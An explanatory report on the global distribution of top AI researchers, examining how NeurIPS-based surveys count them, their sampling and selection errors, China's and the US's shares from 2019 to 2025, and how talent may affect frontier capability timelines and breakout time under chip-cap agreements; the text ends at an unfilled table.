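# Where top AI researchers are trained and work, and whether it changes when countries reach the frontier

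## Why might a country's share of top AI researchers affect when it reaches the frontier?

Top AI researchers are the people who devise and improve the methods behind the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most surveys identify them as authors of papers at a selective machine-learning conference. By that measure, 41 percent now work in China and 34 percent in the United States, according to *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 survey by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A country's share may affect its capability timeline, meaning the dates by which it is likely to reach stated levels of AI capability, because a government that buys chips still needs people who know how to use them.

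### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability available at a given date, so a frontier model from 2024 is no longer one in 2026. To build one, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips to supply computing power (known as "compute"), a very large body of text, code and other training data, and the money to pay for all this and for electricity. It also needs people who can turn these things into a working system and find better ways of doing so.

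AI companies seem to spend only a minority of their research and development (R&D) compute budgets on the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went on final training runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings disclose their spending, the shares were 22.6 percent (MiniMax) and 12.3 percent (Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI). Most of the rest went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than the number of calculations. Even so, most of the money evidently goes on finding out what works, which is the researchers' job.

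### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that achieve the same capability with less computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model this year on 9,000 chips running for three months. If methods improve threefold each year, training an equally good model in three months will take 3,000 of the same chips next year and 1,000 the year after.

Threefold is roughly the historical rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. After a year, the 9,000 chips in the example would fall to about 5,000 if the halving time were 14 months, and to about 1,700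 if it were 5 months. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed even more to better performance than growth in know-how had.

Algorithmic progress has been less even than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains at 2023 compute levels (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the remainder came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training data. If a handful of discoveries accounts for most of the progress, the few people able to make them may matter more than a country's total number of researchers. The gains were also far smaller in small models than in large ones, so the same discovery produces a larger gain for whoever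 has more chips.

### How researchers could bring the date forward

Top researchers can most directly affect when a country reaches the frontier by finding new methods. A country whose researchers discover a more efficient technique can reach a given capability with the chips it already has, instead of waiting for more. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, points to two inventions by the Chinese company DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a model uses while running, and GRPO, a way of training a model by trial and error that uses less compute. The essay also argues that a shortage of chips pushes labs towards risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. But a discovery gives its home country a head start only until others have it. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and labs everywhere have built on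 it since.

Researchers can also get more from a limited number of experiments if they have research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides this skill into choosing a problem (strategic taste) and choosing how to attack it (tactical taste), and describes it as a multiplier on compute. For example, a team whose experiments turn up something useful one time in five learns twice as much from the same chips as a team that succeeds one time in ten.

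For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine a lab in which each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times faster than a human, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. Forethought concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would probably still limit progress, but that the extra labour could produce significantly more insight from the same compute. Five people's judgement of an imaginary lab is weak evidence, but it suggests that good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

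Researchers also carry tacit knowledge from one lab to another. This is know-how that people pick up through practice and personal contact, and that nobody has fully written down. Physics Today's *Who owns a scientist's mind?* describes it as hands-on skill and experience with the research process, and traces a long struggle over whether it belongs to the scientist or the employer. AI companies pay heavily for it. Google spent more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, and part of the team at his start-up, and in June 2026 he left for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) explains that researchers of this rank bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit others like them. Companies are paying more for these researchers even as they try to automate more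 of AI research.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used over 460 million job records to trace AI workers moving among more than 16,000 US companies between 2010 and 2023. They found that firms benefit substantially from other firms' AI investments. This supports the idea that workers spread those benefits when they move, but few of the companies are near the frontier and all are in the US, so the study does not measure how strong the effect is between countries. Research programmes also depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026), so a country that hires one star researcher does not get the rest of the laboratory.

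### Matching the frontier and advancing it

People who write about talent often confuse how soon a country matches what others have done with how fast it advances the frontier. Capability lag measures the first, as the time between a level of capability first appearing anywhere and a given country or company reaching it. A country can keep its lag to a few months for years without ever leading.

Better methods help with both. In the example above, a lab with 3,000 chips can do after one year what used to take 9,000. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. A lab with 9,000 chips and the same improved methods can train a model that would once have taken 27,000, which is the performance effect. So when everybody shares an improvement, followers reach existing capabilities, the leader reaches new ones, and the labs stay in the same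 order.

A lab with few chips has to get more from its efforts than its rivals do. It can invent faster than they can, copy their inventions, or train its own model on the outputs of theirs (often called distillation). Epoch AI argues that only faster invention gives a lab a chance of overtaking the frontier, while the other two mainly help it catch up. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. Rebuilding a system from so little information takes talent, but a different kind from coming up with the idea. Distillation probably depends even less on talent. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges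 from Anthropic's Claude models.

If followers can skip some experiments by copying other labs, they should use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu checked this against the three companies they studied. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 percent without its video models, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

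An economist's model shows how inventing and copying combine over time. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's speed is the sum of two terms:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (gap to the leader)

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's methods. Suppose that the leader stops. A follower six months behind might seem to need six months to draw level, but it needs longer, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. With constant own research, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

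(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the speed from copying divided by the speed from own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is about 3.9, meaning that copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, a six-month lead turns into twelve months of catching up. Gan took the lead and the catch-up time from a published scenario and worked backwards to the 80 percent, so the figure is not an estimate of any real country. With the same twelve months, a lead of four months would imply 94 percent and a lead of eight months 58 percent.

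The model's general pattern carries over. A country's own discoveries add little to its speed while it is far behind, but supply nearly all of it as it nears the frontier. Talent for invention should therefore make a difference late in a race, if at all. However, the model holds the rate of copying, δ, fixed, and a country with better researchers would presumably copy faster too.

### Breakout time and chip caps

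The same quantities matter to proposals for an international agreement to halt or slow frontier development. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to obtain the capability the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear policy, where "breakout" means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a weapon, according to a briefing from the US Congress's research arm (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Under the former nuclear deal's limits on enrichment capacity and uranium stocks, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough material for one weapon at its declared plants, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

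*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, applies the idea to AI and proposes a target of two to three years. It treats chips and permitted capability as adjustable, so if a pause allows stronger models, each party must hold fewer chips to keep the warning time the same. It does not treat talent as adjustable, and assumes a skilled team with ample resources.

A chip cap limits the AI computing hardware that each party to an agreement may hold or use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking a cap by having each party declare the compute it owns and having a verifier establish that no large undeclared clusters exist. Parties with equal caps can still have different breakout times. Suppose two parties have 9,000 chips each and neither learns the other's methods. The better-staffed party triples the efficiency of its methods every year, while the other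 doubles it. After two years, the better-staffed party can do work that would have taken 81,000 chips with the old methods, compared with 36,000 for its rival. Because the cap also limits experiments, how realistic this gap is depends on how much researchers can still discover under it.

Designers of AI agreements have noticed part of this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that the compute required for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would let more actors violate an agreement. For this reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think monitoring this research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it.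 A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) rejects counting and capping altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries compete over all its inputs, including talent.

### Talent goes where the chips and money are

These are reasons to expect an effect, but showing one is much harder. Researchers choose their employers partly for chips and money, so a correlation between talent and capability does not show that talent caused the capability.

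The richest labs strongly attract top researchers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and thinks that the labs with the most compute probably also have the best people. Axios reports that top researchers weigh computing power, financial rewards and each company's prospects of leading the field when they decide where to work, so a lab's success also helps it recruit. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and money is all you need* describes young AI scientists moving towards large established firms, which can afford the hardware. The richest labs would therefore employ the most sought-after researchers and be ahead even if researchers made no difference.

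Carnegie Endowment calls competition between models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". Its own survey gives some reason to doubt this, since more of the researchers it counted work in China than in the United States, yet it reports that American labs release the leading models and Chinese labs follow. Talent may still matter, because export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a shortage of chips could hide their researchers' contribution. To separate the effects of talent and chips, it would help to find cases in which scientists moved for reasons unrelated to equipment or pay, such as a war, a purge or a change in visa rules, or cases in which the supply of chips changed and the researchers stayed where they were.

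## How are top AI researchers counted, and what do the counts miss?

Nobody keeps a register of the world's top AI researchers, so surveys use lists of conference authors instead. The longest-running series uses NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a large annual machine learning meeting. The think tank MacroPolo ran the series for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. After MacroPolo closed, Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, produced the 2025 edition.

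### From conference papers to national shares

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how its staff drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up the authors. The sample had 175 papers and 675 authors for 2019, and 186 papers and 867 authors for 2022. Using LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, the staff recorded where each person took an undergraduate degree, where they went to graduate school and where they now worked. They treated the country of the undergraduate degree as the country of origin. For graduate school, they used the highest degree the person had earned or was working towards. If an author listed two employers on a paper, they chose the one that matched the email address printed there.

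They also recorded the country where each person worked separately from the country where the employer was headquartered, so a Tencent researcher in the United States counts as working in the US for a Chinese company.

Kaiming He's career shows how the rules apply. According to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. There he co-wrote the paper on ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks. Under MacroPolo's rules, he was then a researcher of Chinese origin with a Chinese graduate degree (MacroPolo includes Hong Kong in China), working in China for an American company. He now works in the US, where he has a tenured post at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. He would count as an academic or as industry staff depending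 on his email address.

The methodology also records whether an author is still a graduate student, but doesn't specify whether students count as working in the country of their university. That choice could greatly affect the counts, because students write many conference papers.

For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment kept the definitions but changed how it found people. The data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who ran the study, processed these histories with AI coding tools, and people checked the results. The final sample included 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors. 세계일보 (2026), a South Korean newspaper, describes the 10,280 as those whose undergraduate and graduate histories were both known.

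### The "top 20 percent" and the "top 2 percent"

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) calls NeurIPS authors roughly the top 20 percent of AI research talent. The number comes from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6 percent in 2019 and about 26 percent in 2022. That rate is a share of papers rather than people, so a researcher who submits four papers has four chances to be counted. The count also leaves out anyone who doesn't submit, however good they are.

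The "top 2 percent" are researchers whose papers the organisers chose for oral presentation. There were 190 such papers in 2022, out of 10,411 submissions, and MacroPolo looked up all 955 authors, so those results have no sampling error. However, the share of submissions chosen for oral presentation was more than three times as high in 2022 (1.8 percent) as in 2019 (0.5 percent), which makes comparisons between the two years unreliable.

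The leading country can change depending on whether a count includes all accepted papers or only oral presentations. 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變* (2026) reports an analysis of the 5,356 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Institutions in mainland China had 43.7 percent of all papers and American institutions had 31.9 percent. Among the oral presentations, the US had about 40 percent and China 30 percent. Carnegie's headline figures for 2025 cover all authors, the less selective of the two groups.

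### Sampling error

A survey that looks up only some of the authors will be off by some amount through luck. For a random sample of n people in which a share p has some property, the true share lies within the following distance of p in 95 samples out of 100:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In 2019, 59 percent of the 675 authors sampled worked in the United States, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points either way. Of Carnegie's 10,280 authors, 40.6 percent work in China, with a margin of just under 1 point.

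The 2019 margin of error is too small, though, because MacroPolo sampled papers, not individual researchers. Co-authors often work in the same place, so each additional author on a paper may add little information about where researchers work. If each paper's co-authors all worked in the same country, the survey would in effect have 175 independent observations, and the margin would grow to about 7 points. MacroPolo reports a margin of 7 percent, which is what we would expect from a sample of 175 papers. The actual margin for 2019 is probably between 4 and 7 points.

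Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. About 47 percent of the 2022 sample, or some 400 people, had Chinese undergraduate degrees. Their retention rate, the share who still work in China, has a margin of about 5 percentage points, even if we ignore the problem of co-authors.

### Which authors Carnegie traced

Carnegie's 1-point margin of error would be right if its 10,280 authors had been chosen at random, but the sample included only authors with sufficiently complete profiles. The formula above does not account for the error this selection can cause, and a larger sample would not remove it.

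Suppose that 30 percent of the other 15,397 authors work in China. The true share is then an average of the two groups, weighted by size:

0.40 × 40.6% + 0.60 × 30% = 34.2%

That is more than 6 points below the published figure, an error several times larger than the margin. Without any assumption about where the missing authors work, China's share could be anywhere from 16 percent (if none of them work there) to 76 percent (if all of them do). China's lead is more sensitive to the missing authors than its share is. Carnegie traced 4,174 people working in China and 3,514 in the United States, a difference of 660. That lead disappears if the US share of the missing authors is a little over 4 points higher than China's.

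Carnegie's sample over-represents academics and under-represents people in industry, according to the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. Ma and Yang think this affects the direction of the results for Europe but not for the US or China.

The Economist independently applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37 percent of them worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. If these figures are right, about 35 percent of the authors Carnegie could not trace work in China, and Carnegie's 41 percent for China is a few points too high, though China still ranks first. Some of the difference between the two estimates may also come from definitions, since a Microsoft scientist in Beijing works in China but for an American organisation.

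Random sampling adds a margin of error to China's 5-point lead. The margin is about 3 points if co-authors' countries are independent of one another and about 7 if co-authors always share a country, so the lead is likely but not certain.

The two surveys differ more on where people studied. Carnegie found that 57 percent of authors took their first degree in China, while The Economist found about half. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so people with Chinese degrees were probably more likely to have complete profiles. The surveys almost agree on retention, at 69 and 68 percent.

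### Two sets of figures for 2022

Published figures for the 2022 conference conflict. MacroPolo reported that 42 percent of top researchers worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Carnegie's comparison of 2022 with 2025 puts the 2022 shares at 46.4 and 27.1 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

The two sets come from different samples. Carnegie's analysis included 3,153 authors from 2022, out of 9,617 in total, according to Hindustan Times, while MacroPolo's included 867. Carnegie evidently recounted 2022. The 4-point difference in the US share is within MacroPolo's stated margin, so it could be due to chance, or the larger sample could overrepresent people in the US.

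| Conference | Survey | Authors traced | Work in US | Work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 42% | 28% |
| 2022 | Carnegie | 3,153 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| 2025 | Carnegie | 10,280 | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| 2025 | The Economist | almost 4,000 | 32% | 37% |

Comparisons over time should stay within one kind of sample. The US share falls by 12 points in Carnegie's two rows and by 10 in the two random samples. Comparing MacroPolo's 42 percent for 2022 with Carnegie's 34.2 percent for 2025 would give a fall of only 8.

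### The first degree as a stand-in for origin

Studies use undergraduate degrees mainly because they are easy to find. In an earlier study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) started with the 1,087 authors who had Chinese surnames and looked up a random 69. Degrees are an improvement on surnames, because someone with a Chinese surname may come from a family that left China generations ago.

Surveys that infer researchers' origins from where they earned their first degree misclassify people who left their home country at 18 or earlier. Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known scientists in the field, grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, so the surveys would treat her as American in origin. They would count a Korean who studied at Tsinghua as Chinese. Their counts of Chinese researchers therefore leave out people born in China who went abroad for their first degree. The surveys also don't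 record citizenship, which matters for visas and security clearances.

Writers often infer nationality or birthplace from where researchers studied. MacroPolo's own summary describes 42 percent of top researchers in 2022 as "foreign nationals" working in another country, although its staff collected data on degrees, not citizenship. The Economist uses undergraduate degrees to identify "Chinese-born researchers".

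The proxy also attributes all of a researcher's training to one country. Someone with a bachelor's degree from Peking University and a doctorate from Berkeley learned to do research mainly in California, but counts as Chinese talent that the US attracted. Counting this way is reasonable for studying migration, but less so for judging how well a country trains scientists.

### A larger conference

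NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and, by Carnegie's count, 5,823 in 2025. The acceptance rate has hardly changed, because submissions grew as well. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5 percent. Carnegie's higher total presumably includes papers outside the main track. A paper must still outrank about the same share of its competitors, but about four times as many papers get in as in 2019. If the number of people capable of a major discovery has grown more slowly, they make up a smaller share of the "top" group in each successive count.

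Growth also means that a country's share can fall while its number of researchers rises. Applying Carnegie's percentages to all authors gives about 4,500 in the United States in 2022 and 8,800 in 2025, although the US share fell by 12 points. The estimate for China rose from about 2,600 to 10,400. These figures are rough because they assume that the authors Carnegie traced resemble the rest.

Whether share or headcount matters depends on the question. The ratio between two countries is a natural measure if they are in a race. Headcount is more useful for judging whether a country has enough people to build a frontier model at all, and it can have enough even if its share is falling.

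### Researchers who stop publishing

The most serious gap is at the companies that build frontier models. The Economist points out that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese companies tend to release their models openly and may encourage staff to publish. Chinese academics also often need papers at top conferences to be promoted. These differences raise China's share of authors relative to its share of talent.

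Studies of careers support the idea that good researchers disappear from the conference lists. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a large shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these firms more strongly than a move to a university post. A Becker Friedman Institute study linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records and found that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. Researchers whose conference papers help them get hired by leading companies may therefore publish few papers afterwards.

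The rankings of institutions fit this pattern. In 2022 Google came first and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten, 세계일보 reports. In 2025 Google was seventh and the only company left in the top ten. All three companies are still active in AI research, though the growth of Asian universities would have pushed them down the list in any case.

If Carnegie's shares hold for all 25,677 authors, China leads the United States by about 1,650 people. That lead would disappear if American labs employed 1,650 more non-publishing researchers of the same standard than Chinese labs did. A handful of large companies could plausibly account for that difference, but nobody has counted these researchers.

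Counting only researchers who publish also distorts retention rates. Of the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees whom Carnegie traced, 68.7 percent work in China. If another 500 such people worked at American labs and no longer published, including them would reduce the rate to about 63 percent.

Counts based on conference papers also miss many of the engineers who keep the chips running and prepare the training data. MacroPolo acknowledges the debate over whether countries benefit more from a few elite researchers or from a large workforce of engineers, but takes no side. It counted elite researchers because it expected them to make the breakthroughs.

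### Other ways of counting

Analysts can include every author if they use the affiliations printed on papers and leave out education histories. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) did this for all the papers at NeurIPS 2025. This avoids Carnegie's selection problem but doesn't show where people trained. The paper also found that many leading authors hold both a university post and a job at a large AI lab. It counted both affiliations, whereas MacroPolo's email rule would keep only one.

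MacroPolo decided against ranking researchers by citations because survey articles collect them easily, some groups cite one another to raise their scores, and researchers in some countries are less visible than those in others. It notes that studies based on citations tend to give China a much larger share of top researchers, particularly when they cover more than 100,000 papers and set a low threshold.

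Two counts of active AI researchers nearly agree about China but differ more than fourfold about the United States. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the US, according to 凤凰网. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports that an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the company Dongbi count 52,000 in China and more than 63,000 in the US. Both counts rely on publications, so they presumably differ in which publications qualify and how recently a person must have published. Until someone reconciles them, neither is a sound basis for saying which country has more AI researchers.

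These totals also include students, who make up 47 percent of the Chinese researchers in Digital Science's count and about 30 percent of the Western ones, according to The Economist. Excluding them would cut China's lead in that count from 3.6 times as many researchers as the US to about 2.8 times as many, assuming the Western share holds for the US.

*Talent In Talent Out*, by the European think tank interface, tracks over 1.6 million technical AI workers using online career profiles collected by the company Revelio Labs. The profiles include engineers who never publish, and they show when people change jobs. The share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent by 2025. But the data leave out China's domestic workforce, so they are not enough to compare the US with China.

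Each edition of the NeurIPS survey samples a new set of authors, so the survey alone can't show whether a rise in retention means that fewer young graduates are leaving China or that older ones are returning. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up on 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions to see where they were in 2025. That group is small and excludes anyone who entered the field later.

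When a company names the people behind a model, analysts can look up their careers. This method comes closest to covering the people who build frontier systems, including some who no longer publish at conferences. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 people named on seven DeepSeek papers. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, but that list mixes AI researchers with marketing, design and leadership staff. Companies decide whom to name, and the credits do not show who had the important ideas.

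## Where are top AI researchers trained, and where do they work?

More than half of the world's top AI researchers now come from Chinese universities, and about two-thirds of those graduates work in China. Neither was true in 2019. According to MIT Technology Review (2024), MacroPolo's first survey found ten times as many elite researchers of Chinese origin as a decade earlier, but most had moved to the United States.

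### Results from 2019 to 2025

The table below gives both MacroPolo's and Carnegie's figures for 2022. The last row comes from The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), as do the retention rates for 2019 and for MacroPolo's 2022 sample. MacroPolo's 2022 figure for American first degrees is from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*

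| Conference | Survey | First degree in China | First degree in US | Work in China | Work in US | China's retention rate | US retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% | about a third | – |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% | 58% | – |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46.3% | 19.8% | 27.1% | 46.4% | 56.6% | about 90% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57.4% | 13.3% | 40.6% | 34.2% | 68.7% | 88.7% |
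| 2025 | The Economist | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% | 68% | – |

The Economist classifies researchers' workplaces by the employer's nationality. Carnegie recorded where people worked the year after the conference, according to Hindustan Times, so its 2025 row describes jobs held in 2026.

China was already the largest source of top researchers in 2019, well before it became the country where the most of them work. The share of top researchers who earned their first degree in the US hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, while the share working there fell by 17 percentage points. Both shares have fallen since 2022.

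### Leading as a workplace while losing researchers

China employs more top researchers than any other country and also loses more than any other. Carnegie's counts for 2025, which 세계일보 reports in full, show how both can be true:

China: 5,903 trained there − 1,847 working abroad + 118 trained elsewhere = 4,174

United States: 1,369 trained there − 155 working abroad + 2,300 trained elsewhere = 3,514

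China trains more than four times as many top researchers as the United States, so it still employs the most even though nearly a third of them leave and it attracts almost none from elsewhere. The US employs about 2.6 top researchers for each one it trains. About 97 percent of the top researchers working in China took their first degree there, compared with about 35 percent in the US.

Carnegie describes the differences as a net loss of 1,729 for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States "in 2025", but these are running totals. A scientist who left Beijing for California in 2005 counts the same as one who left last year, so the figures can't show which way people are moving now.

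China's net loss of researchers fell from about 41 percent of all those with Chinese first degrees in Carnegie's 2022 sample to 29 percent in 2025. Carnegie also reports that in 2025 there were 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the US for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. That ratio depends on a very small number of US-origin researchers in China. About 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2025 sample work in the US, which implies about 40 US-origin researchers in China. The 2022 ratio implies about ten.

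### Why China's share rose

China's share of the workforce depends on how many researchers it trains, how many of them stay and how many arrive from elsewhere:

share working in China = (share with Chinese first degrees × retention rate) + share arriving from elsewhere

2022: 46.3% × 56.6% + 0.89% = 27.1%

2025: 57.4% × 68.7% + 1.15% = 40.6%

Training and retention each account for about half of the rise. If only the share of first degrees had changed, the product of that share and the retention rate would have risen by 6.3 points. If only retention had changed, it would have risen by 5.6. Together they added 13.2 points, more than the sum of the two, because the higher retention rate applied to a larger group. Splitting the extra equally gives 7.0 points for training and 6.3 for retention. New arrivals added another 0.3.

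Neither the growth in China's graduates nor its higher retention rate would have been enough by itself to put China ahead of the US. With its 2025 graduates but its 2022 retention rate, China would have had about 34 percent of the workforce. The US would have had more than its actual 34.2 percent, since many of the additional graduates leaving China would have gone there.

The same calculation with the random samples attributes more of the increase to retention. Between MacroPolo's 2022 survey and The Economist's 2025 survey, China's share of first degrees rose by 4 points and its retention rate by 10, so training contributed about 2.5 points to the increase and retention about 5. This split is rough because the 4-point change is well within the margin of error for 2022. But Carnegie's 57 percent is probably too high, which would exaggerate the contribution of training, so retention probably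 contributed at least half. It also contributed about half between 2019 and 2022, when the share of first degrees and the retention rate both rose much faster.

Most of the researchers who now stay in China would previously have gone to the United States. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the US fell from 31.8 to 21.2 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the 12-point rise in the share who stay in China.

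However, this doesn't explain most of the American decline. The US share of the workforce fell by 12 points, about 6 because a smaller proportion of top researchers had American first degrees, and another 6 because a smaller proportion had trained abroad and come to the US. Chinese-origin researchers account for only about 2.5 points of the second 6, and people from other countries for the rest.

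Carnegie gives two likely reasons why more Chinese graduates stay in China. China's AI industry has more jobs for them, and American visa rules have tightened, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Carnegie cites a visa order from June 2020, and the timing is plausible because a student who could not start an American doctorate that year would have been publishing from somewhere else by 2025. The survey data can't show how much each reason contributed.

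Some of the rise in retention may also be temporary. About three-fifths of the Chinese graduates in The Economist's sample continued their studies at home, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. If the surveys count doctoral students as working where they study, a student in Beijing who later takes a job in California counts as retained until the move.

China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States (凤凰网), a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Among top AI researchers, the ratio of Chinese to American first degrees rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 4.3 in 2025, so China went from having fewer top researchers per science or engineering graduate than the US to having somewhat more. This comparison is loose, since most conference authors didn't graduate in 2020.

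The Economist projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the US by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. Repeating the changes since 2022 would give China 46 percent of top researchers and the US 22 percent. But both trends have slowed. China's share rose by 17 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 9 since then, while the US share fell by 17 and then 10. If the changes keep slowing at the same rate, the ratio in 2028 will be closer to 1.6 to 1.

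### Other countries

No other country comes close to these two. The next table compares Carnegie's results with The Economist's chart of top researchers by country, converted into percentages. The chart's entries add up to about 5,760, which is more than the magazine's sample of almost 4,000 authors but close to the number of accepted papers, so the chart probably counts one lead author per paper.

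| Place | First degrees, 2022 | First degrees, 2025 | Work there, 2025 (Carnegie) | Work there, 2025 (The Economist) | Retention rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe without the UK | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 12% | 60% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 77% |
| United Kingdom | – | – | 3.0% | 4.0% | – |
| Singapore | – | – | 2.6% | 2.7% | – |
| Canada | – | – | – | 2.4% | – |
| India | 6.2% | 4.0% | – | 0.5% | 10% |

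Europe employs more of the researchers in the sample than it trained, while South Korea employs fewer. South Korea keeps 77 percent of the people it trains but attracts few others, so it trained about 590 and employs 487. Europe keeps only 60 percent, but more people arrive than leave, so it trained about 660 and employs 706. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless presents South Korea as a success and Europe as faltering, mainly because of their retention rates and university rankings.

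Carnegie also seems to undercount Europe. Its estimate of 7 percent is far below The Economist's 12 percent, which is consistent with the bias that Ma and Yang acknowledge in their European results. The two sources' figures for South Korea and Singapore are much closer.

The United Kingdom has a larger share than Singapore in both, but not by much given that its population is more than ten times as large. City AM reports that no British university is among the ten that produced the most first degrees in The Economist's sample.

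Canada's share of first degrees fell between 2019 and 2022, according to MacroPolo. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese article on The Economist's analysis, reports that the shares of Canada, India and Europe fell up to 2025, while the rest of Asia's held steady at about 18 percent.

India trains many more top researchers than it employs. Of the 411 people in Carnegie's sample with Indian first degrees, only about 40 work in India, the lowest retention rate of the 11 countries and regions it tracked. MacroPolo found that a fifth of Indian-trained researchers worked in India in 2022, up from almost none in 2019, but that fifth was only about ten people if Indians made up 6 percent of its sample, as they did of Carnegie's for that year. The apparent rise to a fifth and the apparent fall to Carnegie's figure of about a tenth could both be due to chance.

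Even so, the number of researchers with Indian first degrees rose as the conference grew. If Carnegie's percentages hold for all authors, it rose from about 600 in 2022 to 1,000 in 2025, while the number with American first degrees rose from 1,900 to 3,400 and the number with Chinese first degrees rose from 4,500 to 14,700.

### From Google to Peking University

Universities have displaced companies at the top of Carnegie's ranking of workplaces, and Chinese universities have displaced American ones.

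| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
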